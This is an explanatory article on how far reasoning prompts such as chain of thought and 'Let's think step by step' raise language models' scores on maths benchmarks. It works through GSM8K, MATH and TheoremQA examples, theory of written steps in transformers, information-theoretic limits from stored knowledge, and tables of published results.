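# Can prompting alone raise a language model's score on maths tests? Reasoning scaffolds and the limits of stored knowledge

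## Prompt scaffolds, stored knowledge and two kinds of maths test

A reasoning scaffold is a prompt, or a fixed sequence of prompts, that makes a language model work through a problem in steps without changing the model. Interest in scaffolds grew rapidly in 2022, when researchers at Google found that putting a few worked examples before a question could more than double a large model's score on school word problems. The gains have been much less clear on maths tests that require university theorems. A natural explanation is that a scaffold can only use what the model already stores, and that a model without a calculator or a reference book cannot compute or look things up reliably.

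### Models, weights and prompts

A language model is a program that estimates how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far. A token is a word or a fragment of one. For example, a splitter shown in *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) keeps "beautiful" whole but cuts "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer ends. It can always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding), or it can draw at random according to the probabilities, in which case repeated runs can give different answers.

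The model calculates the probabilities with a long formula whose constants are called weights, or parameters. PaLM, the Google model used in many of the early scaffold experiments, has 540 billion of them. During training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Any fact, theorem or method that the model can later produce unaided has to come from the weights. Many papers call this stored knowledge parametric knowledge. Developers can also finetune a model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Finetuning changes the weights again and so can add knowledge.

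A prompt is the text that goes into the model before it starts to generate. It can steer the model and supply new information, but it doesn't change the model's weights. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, the model therefore keeps nothing from one call to the next unless software copies the earlier text into the new prompt. All of this text must fit into the context window, the limit on how many tokens the model can take in at once.

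Scaffolds and training are easy to confuse because both can involve many attempts at one problem. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, sampled 100 solutions to each problem and trained a second network, a verifier, to pick the best one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 and took the most common final answer. Both methods use test-time compute, meaning computation while answering, but only Wang's is a scaffold, since it trains nothing. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a newer practice, in which developers finetune models on written-out reasoning for problems whose answers a program can check. The result is a reasoning model, which writes long reasoning without being asked, so a prompt that only requests steps has less to add.

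Researchers measure the effect of a scaffold with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. A model's score is the percentage it gets right. They run the same model on the benchmark with the scaffold and with direct answers, which include no written reasoning. The gain is the difference between the two scores. A model that scores 20% with direct answers and 50% with a scaffold has a gain of 30 percentage points.

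### The main scaffolds

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before the test question, each solved in short sentences. In their illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After an example that shows only a final answer, the model answers 27. After one that shows the steps, it writes 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. The chain of thought is the reasoning the model writes before its final answer.

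Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples from the prompt and added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question. They then ran the model again on the question, the added sentence and the model's response, followed by a short phrase to prompt the final answer.

Wang and colleagues' self-consistency method uses a prompt like these to sample many chains of thought, then takes the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it.

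Other scaffolds break the problem into parts. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) introduced least-to-most prompting, in which the model lists easier subproblems and then solves them in order, with each answer pasted into the next prompt. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, includes a much simpler version, Plan-and-Solve, which just tells the model to devise a plan and carry it out.

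Finally, a scaffold can make the model check its own work. In *Self-Refine* (2023), a single model writes a draft, gives feedback on it and revises it, in a loop. Van Duijn and colleagues ask of all such methods why the model did not give the better answer in the first place.

### A milk problem and a Brownian motion problem

Cobbe and colleagues include a word problem about Mrs. Lim, whose cows gave 68 gallons of milk yesterday morning, 82 gallons yesterday evening, and 18 gallons fewer this morning than yesterday morning. She sells some of the milk at $3.50 a gallon and has 24 gallons left. How much money did she make from the milk?

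This morning's milk comes to 68 − 18 = 50 gallons. The total is 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 gallons, of which she sold 200 − 24 = 176, for 176 × 3.50 = 616 dollars. Every number comes either from the question or from an earlier line. The solver only has to notice that yesterday's milk still counts and know that takings are price times quantity. This is a self-contained problem, meaning that it states everything needed except ordinary language, arithmetic and logic. The boundary is slightly blurry, since Cobbe and colleagues note that some of their questions rely on background facts such as the number of days in a week.

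*TheoremQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2023), a test of university theorems, includes this question: if W is standard Brownian motion, what is the probability that W(1) + W(2) is greater than 2?

Brownian motion, or the Wiener process, is a mathematical model of a quantity that wanders at random, and W(t) is its position at time t. The solver needs to know its definition to make progress. The path starts at zero. Its change over any stretch of time, called an increment, follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance equal to the length of the stretch. Increments over stretches that do not overlap are independent.

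With those facts in hand the problem is short. Write D for the movement between time 1 and time 2, so that W(2) = W(1) + D. Then

W(1) + W(2) = 2W(1) + D.

W(1) and D are independent, and each has variance 1. Doubling a random quantity multiplies its variance by four, and the variances of independent quantities add, so the sum has variance 4 × 1 + 1 = 5. The sum is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √5 ≈ 2.236, so the threshold of 2 is 2/√5 ≈ 0.894 standard deviations above the mean. The area under the bell curve beyond that point is about 0.186.

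The step that no amount of careful reasoning supplies is the definition. The question contains the name of the process and two times, and nothing in those words yields independent, normal increments. Suppose a solver remembers that W(1) has variance 1 and W(2) has variance 2 but not how the two are related, and treats them as independent. The variances then add up to 3, the threshold sits at 2/√3 ≈ 1.155 standard deviations, and the answer comes out at about 0.124. The arithmetic is right, and so is every step that follows from the false assumption. Rereading the question will not expose the mistake, because the fact that contradicts it is not there. (Even the summary of the theorem that Chen and colleagues print beside the question omits the start at zero, which the word "standard" has to convey.)

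The last step requires the area under the bell curve, which has no simple formula, so people look it up in a table or use a computer. A model working alone has to recall a nearby table entry or work through an approximation in text. It could do that in principle, but it can easily make mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues found that their models often miscalculated even on school problems, and trained them to use a calculator. Such a calculator is a tool, something outside the model that it can call, like a search engine or a proof checker.

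Chen and colleagues sort wrong answers on their test in a way that fits this example. The model may not know the theorem, may know it but use the wrong formula, or may only miscalculate. More careful working could plausibly fix a miscalculation and some wrong formulas, but it is hard to see how it could help a model that doesn't know the theorem.

Majority voting has the same problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the vote can succeed even if only 30% of attempts are right, because the correct attempts agree on one value while the wrong ones scatter. Slips in the milk problem may well scatter, but solvers who treat W(1) and W(2) as independent all get 0.124. If 30% of a model's attempts gave 0.186 and 40% gave 0.124, a vote over enough attempts would almost always pick 0.124. The guide lists steady improvement with more samples as a property of the method, but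 that holds only where the right answer is the most common one.

### Where the usual benchmarks fall

A theorem-based test is a maths test whose questions are hard to answer without a particular theorem or definition that is not given in the question. Four benchmarks common in research on scaffolds fit this description to different degrees.

GSM8K, the source of the milk problem, contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve and need no maths beyond early algebra. It is the standard self-contained benchmark and is now an easy one. Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 92% on it.

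BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 tasks, many of them logic and language puzzles. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), its compilers took the 6,511 questions from a larger collection, BIG-bench, choosing tasks on which no model had yet beaten the average human rater. Much of the set is self-contained, but *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) lists humour and reasoning about world events among the skills BIG-Bench Hard draws on. That paper also notes that eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers, so blind guessing already scores well on those.

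MATH contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. It is the hardest of the four tests to classify, because its problems differ in how much stored knowledge they need. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) gives two sample problems that show this. The first is to count the different pairs of marbles that Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. It can be solved without a formula by listing the pairs. There is one pair of yellows and there are six pairs of different colours, so the answer is 7. The second is to find the product of the real parts of the two solutions of x² + 2x = i. The printed solution rewrites 1 + i in polar form and then applies a half-angle identity, neither of which the question mentions. Chen and colleagues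 also seem undecided about how to classify MATH. They describe it in their text as a test of mathematical skill rather than theorems, but mark it in their comparison of datasets as involving theorems.

Of the tests, MMLU depends most on knowledge. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues designed it to measure what models learn in their initial training (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). Its 15,908 multiple-choice questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Only some of these subjects are mathematical, so MMLU tests knowledge more than maths.

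### Three propositions

The explanation that scaffolds are limited by what a model stores bundles together three claims, and evidence can count against any one of them without touching the others:

1. Scaffolds raise scores without adding knowledge.
2. Scaffolds help most on self-contained problems.
3. Stored knowledge and the lack of tools cap the gains.

Scaffolds can add knowledge when they include worked examples. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on SCAN, a task of translating commands such as "jump left" into sequences of actions, and wrote 14 translation examples that covered the meaning of every command. When they used these examples in an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, the best model got 16.2% of the longer commands right. With eight further examples of how to split a long command into short ones, it got 99.7%. The model had the rules in both prompts, but it also needed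 a way to apply them piece by piece.

Wei and colleagues used GSM8K to test whether a chain of thought helps only by helping the model recall stored knowledge. If so, it should help even when it comes after the answer, but with the reasoning placed last, scores were about the same as with direct answers. Having the model print a row of dots as long as the necessary equation, which gave it extra computation but no written steps, did not help either. The gains on word problems therefore seem to come from the intermediate steps themselves. However, Wei and colleagues saw the benefit only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more, and in 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues had found that writing out solutions first lowered accuracy on MATH.

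The claim about self-contained problems applies to those that take several steps. On the one-step problems in their collection, Wei and colleagues found that worked reasoning either improved scores very slightly or lowered them. Kojima and colleagues likewise got no benefit on the simplest arithmetic sets, and on CommonsenseQA, a quiz on everyday knowledge, their scaffold lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%. Comparing gains across benchmarks also doesn't isolate the effect of stored knowledge. Theorem-based questions tend to be longer and harder than word problems as well as more demanding of knowledge, and any of these differences could shrink a gain. A cleaner experiment gives the same model the same question with and without the theorem in the prompt.

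If missing knowledge caps a model's score, printing the definition of Brownian motion above the question should raise it, and if calculation is the limit, a code interpreter should. More votes or more rounds of checking should do little in either case, unless the errors are occasional slips. But a model can store a rule and still not use it, as Hendrycks and colleagues showed with GPT-3. The model correctly expanded PEMDAS, the school acronym for the order of operations in arithmetic, and then completed (1 + 1) × 2 with 3. A low score on a theorem-based test therefore does not establish that the theorem is missing from the weights. If it is missing, no scaffold can bring it out, but if the model stores it and fails to apply it, a prompt that makes the model write the rule down before calculating may still help.

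## What theory says a prompt can and cannot add to a fixed model

Theoretical work on computation explains why writing out steps lets a model solve problems that it cannot answer directly. Work on information sets a limit on what extra reasoning can recover from fixed weights. This limit is firm for facts such as birthdays but applies only partly to mathematics.

### Why written steps help

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of layers. For every token in the text, each layer computes a list of numbers from the lists that the layer below produced for that token and the earlier ones. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, but the layers run one after another, so a model with 40 layers performs roughly 40 rounds of computation before it outputs a token, however long the question is. That is too few for a problem that needs hundreds of rounds,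 each dependent on the last. But if the model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input for the next token, and the layers can build on it.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved this for two pieces of school mathematics, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They worked modulo a prime, which means keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. With the prime 11, for example, 7 + 8 is 4. A written solution then runs

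(7 + 8) × (9 − 3 × 2) = 4 × (9 − 3 × 2) = 4 × (9 − 6) = 4 × 3 = 1.

Each stage carries out one operation and copies everything else. To produce the next token, the model only has to find an operation whose inputs are ready and look up its result, or copy a symbol, and neither job gets harder as the expression grows. Feng and colleagues showed that a transformer with five layers and a fixed width can write such solutions for expressions of any chosen length. Direct answers are much harder. For any fixed number of layers, and any width that grows only polynomially with the length of the expression, there is a length at which the transformer cannot always give the right answer straight away. (The proof assumes that two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, a widely believed conjecture.)

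They also trained small transformers on these problems and two others. Models that learned to write the steps scored nearly perfectly with three layers, even on systems of equations with five unknowns, where a correct solution takes about 500 tokens. Models that learned to answer directly mostly scored below 60%, even with more layers.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved more generally that, with T written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out any computation that a circuit of T logic gates can perform, because each written token can record the output of one gate. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, however, the steps do not lift the limit that Li and colleagues proved for direct answers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*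 (2023) similarly concludes that, on sequential problems, a chain of thought adds real power when its length grows in proportion to the input.

One of Li and colleagues' test problems was to combine a long list of rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one of five positions. To test whether the steps help only by giving the model more to learn from in training, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without feeding them back in as input. On the serial problems, these models always did worse than the ones that wrote the steps and read them back.

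In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how long a problem a transformer can solve without writing down intermediate results. In their main task, the model reads a list of rotations, drawn from the 60 that map a solid onto itself, and gives their combined effect. Answering directly, a two-layer model could handle about 8 rotations, a four-layer model about 30 and an eight-layer model about 110. A four-layer model that wrote the running result after every rotation was right at every length they tried, up to 128. Replacing these written results with filler cut accuracy to about 1 in 60, the rate for guessing. Wei and colleagues likewise found that a row of dots is no substitute for written steps.

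He and colleagues then tried the erasing experiment on reasoning models and real maths questions. They let each model finish its chain of thought, replaced the text with filler and forced an immediate answer. On MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH, four models' scores fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. Qwen3-32B, the largest of them, lost 82 points on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students. The losses show how much these models depend on what they write, but they do not isolate serial computation, because a chain of thought also holds recalled formulas and, by the end, usually the answer itself. When He and colleagues kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on the AIME problems, the model got 33% right, and that half already contained the answer for 38% of the problems.

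This makes it plausible that a scaffold can raise scores without adding knowledge. But the positive theorems prove only that suitable weights exist, and a prompt has to work with the weights that training produced. Feng and colleagues say they do not explain how a prompt triggers the writing of steps, or why larger models benefit more. Trained models can fall far short of what the theorems show is possible. When He and colleagues put the rotation problem into words, Qwen3-32B with its full reasoning got 62% right for lists of four rotations and only 29% for lists of eight, although in principle a far smaller transformer can solve both perfectly.

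### A ceiling set by the weights

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) make the argument for a ceiling in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They wanted to explain why longer reasoning did little to improve the accuracy of 14 reasoning models on factual questions.

They begin with an idealised kind of question that they call an arbitrary fact. Each question has a finite list of candidate answers, all equally likely to be correct, and the correct answers to different questions are independent. A birthday is close to this. Knowing a thousand other people's birthdays does not help with the next person's, and neither does thinking hard about the name.

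They then define the methods the argument covers. A method may query the model any number of times, and each query may depend on the question and all the model's earlier replies. The method then computes an output from the transcript, the full record of queries and replies. The weights stay fixed and no information comes in from outside. Long chains of thought, majority votes and loops of self-criticism all fit this description.

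The true answer can then influence the output only by one route:

true answer → trained model → transcript → output.

The true answer affects the model through the training text, if that text mentions the fact. The model produces every reply in the transcript, and the output depends on nothing but the question and the transcript. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, says that along such a chain no stage can carry more information about the start than the stage before it. Writing I(A; X) for the information that X carries about the true answer A, Zhao and colleagues get

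I(A; output) ≤ I(A; transcript) ≤ I(A; model).

Information is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to rule out half of a set of equally likely candidates. The bound does not depend on the number of queries, so it is the same for a vote over a million samples as for a single sample.

To turn information into accuracy, they use Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate for anyone guessing from limited information. With m equally likely candidates and I bits about the answer in the model, it becomes

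probability of error ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, so that log₂ m is about 9.97. If the model holds no information about the answer, the error rate is at least 1 − 1/9.97, or about 90%. If it holds one bit, the error rate is at least 1 − 2/9.97, or about 80%. With about four bits, the minimum falls to 50%.

The inequality's minimum error rate is lower than the true one. With no information, even the best guess among the 1,000 candidates is wrong 99.9% of the time. The gap comes from the 1 in the formula, which stands for the uncertainty over whether the guess is right. The proof sets this at its largest possible value, although someone who is almost certainly wrong has little uncertainty about it. For a question with two possible answers the minimum is zero, so the inequality rules nothing out. Abstentions count as errors, so a model that has no information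 about the 1,000 candidates but answers 60% of such questions must give wrong answers to at least 50% of all the questions.

Zhao and colleagues call a question information-limited when the model holds so little information about the answer that no amount of further reasoning will help much. They call it compute-limited when the model holds enough information but does not fully extract or use it, so more reasoning can help.

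### Birthdays and theorems

It is tempting to apply the same bound to a maths test and conclude that a model without the theorem is stuck. The AIME even has the right number of candidates, since every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. But a well-posed maths question has only one possible answer, which follows from the question, the definitions of its terms and the axioms. Nothing about it is random. Zhao and colleagues give a version of the bound for candidates that are not equally likely:

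probability of error ≥ (H − I − 1) / log₂ m,

where H is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, for someone who has the question but no model. If the question settles the answer, H is zero and the right-hand side is negative. The minimum error rate disappears. Zhao and colleagues do not draw this conclusion about mathematics themselves, but it follows directly from their formula.

The MATH problem about x² + 2x = i shows how a solver can do without a missing formula. A half-angle identity would save some work, but a solver who has never seen one, or polar form, can use school algebra instead. Adding 1 to both sides gives (x + 1)² = 1 + i. Writing the square root of 1 + i as a + bi, squaring it and matching the real and imaginary parts gives a² − b² = 1 and 2ab = 1. Substituting b = 1/(2a) leads to 4a⁴ − 4a² − 1 = 0, so a² = (1 + √2)/2. The real parts of the solutions are −1 + a and −1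 − a, so their product, which is the required answer, is 1 − a² = (1 − √2)/2.

Ordinary information theory cannot express this difference because it ignores how much computation is needed to use information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. They fix a family of predictors that the observer can run. The usable information that X holds about Y is how much the best predictor's average score improves when it sees X, where the score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value of Y. If the family contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary information.

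Xu and colleagues' main example is encryption. Someone who intercepts an RSA-encrypted message and knows the public key has all the information needed to recover the text, given unlimited computing. The encrypted and plain versions therefore carry the same ordinary information about whatever the message concerns. But a reader with realistic computing power can use only the plain version, so decryption creates usable information, which Xu and colleagues describe as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, describes the same effect more carefully, saying that processing adds no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, likewise argue that the conservation of information sets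 a ceiling, while the choice of representation and search procedure determines how much of the available information a system with finite resources can reach.

Mathematics is closely analogous, though that is an inference rather than a claim in any of these papers. The question and axioms correspond to the encrypted message, the theorem to the plaintext, and a chain of thought that derives the theorem to decryption.

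The parallel also shows why a missing theorem can still hurt. An RSA public key determines the private key in principle, but an eavesdropper cannot realistically work it out by thinking harder. Similarly, if deriving a university theorem takes more steps than a model can carry out without a mistake, the model will fail much as it does on a birthday that its weights do not hold. A better reasoner, or the same model with more test-time compute, may be able to derive the theorem, but no amount of reasoning will recover the birthday.

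Definitions are an exception, because a model cannot derive from axioms what mathematicians mean by a term such as "standard Brownian motion". If the model neither stores the definition nor can work it out from what it does store, the TheoremQA question about W(1) + W(2) is information-limited. Once the model has the definition, it only has to calculate. Theorem-based tests therefore mix the two kinds of limit, often within one question.

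Zhao and colleagues allow for such mixtures. They write the answer as a function of the question and some background knowledge. Their example is a science question that requires recalling a principle and then applying it. More reasoning can help a model apply the principle, or retrieve it if the model stores it, but cannot supply a principle that is absent. For mathematics, one can go further than they do, because the background knowledge often follows from simpler knowledge that the model does store.

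### Prompts that carry information about the answer

The chain from the true answer to the output also assumes that the model is the only source of information about the answer. A search engine breaks that assumption. Zhao and colleagues show that the ceiling is then the combined information in the model and the outside source. In their experiment, extra reasoning helped GPT-5-mini only when it could search.

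They have retrieval and tools in mind, but the same mathematics applies when a person writes a hint into the prompt. With the same 1,000 candidates and a model that holds no information about the answer, a prompt that gives the answer's last digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits and lowers the minimum error rate from 90% to 57%. A prompt that gives the whole answer lowers it to zero. "Let's think step by step" is the same for every question, and its writer did not know the answers, so it adds no information about them and the minimum stays at 90%.

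Most prompts fall somewhere between these cases. A worked example may contain a rule that the test question needs, as with the SCAN commands. A theorem printed above a question supplies background knowledge, and choosing the right theorem for each question also gives away part of the solution. Even a generic instruction can carry a little information about the answers if its author tried many versions on the test questions and kept the best. Choosing one of 1,000 candidate prompts this way adds at most about 10 bits across the whole test.

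### Prompt length and 90 competition problems

In a more recent theory of prompt length, *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study hard prompts, which are made of ordinary tokens. Soft prompts, by contrast, are lists of numbers that a developer optimises and inserts into the model's input. The paper measures a prompt by its effect on the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to a particular correct answer text, and compares the prompt's length with the length of that text.

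A short prompt, meaning one whose length grows more slowly than the answer's (for instance, as its square root), provably has little effect on a sufficiently long answer. The prompt may strongly affect the beginning of the output, but as the text gets longer, the prompt makes up less and less of what the model reads, and the average loss per token is almost the same as it would be without the prompt. There are also far fewer short prompts than long answers, so for any model there are some long answers that no short prompt can produce.

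Prompts much longer than the answer have the opposite problem. With a long enough prompt, a model that answers one question correctly will give nearly the same answer, with nearly the same probability, to any other question of the same length that ends with the same token. Prompts whose length is proportional to that of the answer can avoid both problems, but Yu and colleagues prove this only for specially constructed transformers.

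Finding the best prompt of limited length is NP-hard, even for a single question, so probably no efficient method always finds it. A prompt's success on a sample of questions reliably carries over to new ones only if the sample is large compared with the number of tokens in the prompt.

The theorem about short prompts is weak evidence against scaffolds. It limits the change in the average loss per token, but small changes add up over a long answer. If a prompt lowers the loss by 0.01 per token over 1,000 tokens, the probability of the whole text rises by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The theorem also concerns one fixed answer text, whereas a maths test accepts any solution that ends in the right number. A scaffold mainly affects whether the model starts to write steps. This happens at the beginning of the output, where the theorem allows prompts to have a large effect. Yu and colleagues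 themselves accept that short instructions can improve reasoning when answers are not too long.

Yu and colleagues tested the theory on 90 AIME problems from 2023 to 2025, with four models and three kinds of prompt. The short prompt was "Please provide a strict proof step by step". For the medium prompt, they compressed each problem's answer to about a tenth of its length, keeping the core idea but dropping key steps. The long prompt combined all 90 medium prompts and was the same for every problem. The table shows how many of the 90 problems each model solved in one attempt and, after the slash, in at least one of ten attempts (pass@10).

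| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 / 13 | 19 / 21 | 30 / 45 | 59 / 76 |
| Short | 12 / 13 | 19 / 21 | 30 / 45 | 59 / 76 |
| Medium | 42 / 49 | 72 / 73 | 75 / 80 | 84 / 88 |
| Long | 30 / 34 | 61 / 63 | 59 / 62 | 77 / 80 |

The medium prompts worked best by far, but they were hints. For a problem about three simultaneous equations in logarithms, the prompt tells the model to write a, b and c for the logarithms of x, y and z, lists the three resulting linear equations, and names the expression to compute, which leaves little except arithmetic. In terms of the information bound, these prompts add information from an outside source that has seen the answers, so their success is no evidence that a prompt of the right length can get more out of the same weights. It does show that Qwen-14B, which went from 19 problems to 72, could carry out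 the solution to at least 53 problems once it had the idea, though on its own it had failed to find the idea or follow it through.

The long prompt also contained the right hint for every problem, along with 89 wrong ones, and every model did better with it than with no prompt. Yu and colleagues say models scored lower than with the medium prompts because they picked up ideas that belonged to other problems. Given the long prompt, one model treated the logarithm problem as a counting exercise and answered 13. This looks more like distraction than the effect in the theorem, where the question hardly matters. The long prompt was only about nine times as long as a typical answer, and a model whose output ignored the question could not have solved 77 different problems, as GPT-OSS-120B did.

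With the short prompt, all four models solved exactly as many problems as they did with no prompt, whether they had one attempt or ten. These eight exact ties are a little surprising, since repeated sampling usually changes the count by a few problems even when the prompt stays the same. Yu and colleagues did find that, in most cases, the first mistake came later in the solution with the short prompt. They needed written solutions to locate that mistake, so the models were already working through the problems without being told to. The short prompt was therefore compared with unprompted reasoning rather than with direct answers. Its lack of effect does not conflict with the large gains that Wei and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues measured on word problems.

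## Prompt comparisons on self-contained problems

Much of the evidence that scaffolds help comes from three papers published in the first half of 2022, which compared prompts mainly on school word problems and small puzzles. Later comparisons over a much wider range of tasks confirmed large gains on mathematics and formal logic but found little gain elsewhere. Written reasoning has also helped little on at least one self-contained puzzle.

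### The experiments of 2022

Wei and colleagues compared their worked examples with a prompt that gave only the final answers to the same example questions. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that some of the models solved. (The GPT-3 sizes are estimates.)

| Model | Parameters | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
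| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, rose from 19.7% to 63.1%. The previous best score was 55%, from a GPT-3 model that Cobbe and colleagues had finetuned and paired with a trained verifier.

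Below 10 billion parameters, a chain of thought usually lowered the score. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for a benefit at around 100 billion, although their figures show PaLM gaining 20 points at 62 billion. The smaller models wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense. To see what size adds, Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong answers from the 62-billion PaLM. In 20 of them the model had misunderstood the question, and in 18 it had left out a step. The largest PaLM got many of these right. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces Tracy can cut from a 4-foot wire. The 62-billion model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the largest converted 4 feet to 48 inches and answered 8. The question doesn't state that a foot has 12 inches. The 62-billion model probably had this common fact stored but failed to use it.

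Kojima and colleagues got gains of similar size without any examples. When prompted with "Let's think step by step", a 2022 version of GPT-3 went from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step word problems. PaLM went from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. The GPT-3 model also improved from 31.3% to 52.4% on puzzles about people swapping objects, and from 0.2% to 57.6% on joining the last letters of four names. Here too, small models gained nothing. Some of these gains depend on how the researchers asked for the direct answer. On puzzles about whether a coin is still heads up, the score for direct answers was 12.8% with one closing phrase and 53.8% with another.

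Majority voting raised scores further. With eight worked examples, Wang and colleagues used it to raise PaLM's GSM8K score from 56.9% to 74.4%. With the single sentence instead of the examples, voting raised PaLM's score from 43.0% to 70.1%. The wrong answers on GSM8K evidently varied enough for the right one to win many of the votes.

Miscalculation accounted for only a few of the large models' errors. Wei and colleagues ran the equations in finished chains of thought through a calculator and passed the corrected results on to later equations. This raised PaLM's score from 56.9% to 58.6% and GPT-3's from 46.9% to 49.6%. They also checked 50 wrong LaMDA answers by hand and found that 46% needed only a small repair, such as fixing a sum or adding a step, while the other 54% contained serious misunderstandings.

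### Arithmetic that the models already knew

Wei and colleagues' results on MAWPS, a collection of word problems divided by difficulty, are the strongest sign that these gains came from stored knowledge. On the problems that take a single operation, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% both with direct answers and with a chain of thought. On MultiArith, the subset with several operations, a chain of thought raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%. With a chain of thought, the largest GPT-3's score fell from 90.9% to 88.8% on the one-step problems and rose from 33.8% to 91.7% on MultiArith.

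So both models could pick the right operation and carry it out when a problem needed only one. They failed when they had to do several in a row and give only the last result, and writing down the intermediate results removed most of these failures. This is what the theory of written steps predicts. Kojima and colleagues' sentence worked without teaching any arithmetic.

A prompt comparison keeps the weights fixed, so if a general instruction raises the score, the model must already have had the means to solve the extra problems. Wei and colleagues argue that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. The gain on word problems is therefore what one would expect if the model already knew all the necessary arithmetic. It doesn't show how well the scaffold would work on a problem whose key theorem the model doesn't store, because school word problems rarely require a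 theorem that a large model lacks.

### What in the prompt does the work

Wei and colleagues replaced the reasoning in their prompt examples with only the equation. This did not help on GSM8K, where LaMDA scored 5.4% with equations, 6.5% with direct answers and 14.3% with reasoning in full sentences. On the easier MAWPS problems, equations raised LaMDA's score from 43.2% to 50.1%, and full sentences raised it to 57.9%.

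In one of their examples, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20, and the model has to find his total. Prompted for the equation only, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and gave the answer as 6. The equation mixes up minutes and points. It happens to equal the right answer, 9, so the model also miscalculated. When it wrote sentences, the model first worked out that 25% more than 4 is 5, then added 4 and 5.

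The style of the sentences mattered much less. Three of the paper's authors independently wrote reasoning for the same examples, and LaMDA scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K with their versions. It scored 11.1% with a deliberately terse version and about 12.6% with examples written by crowd workers with no background in machine learning. All of these scores are well above the 6.5% for direct answers. Outside arithmetic, results depended more on who wrote the prompt. On the coin puzzle, one author's examples gave 99.6% and another's gave 71.4%. Two of the authors couldn't write a prompt that worked for reversing a list of five items, and a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

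Kojima and colleagues varied their single sentence in 16 ways on MultiArith, where the direct score was 17.7%:

| Added text | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7 |
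| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |

The prompt "First," contains no advice, yet it does nearly as well as the best sentence, probably because the natural way to continue it is to write a step. Prompts that don't lead the model to write steps barely change the score. This fits the information-theoretic view that a generic instruction adds no information about the answers and can only change how the model uses what it stores.

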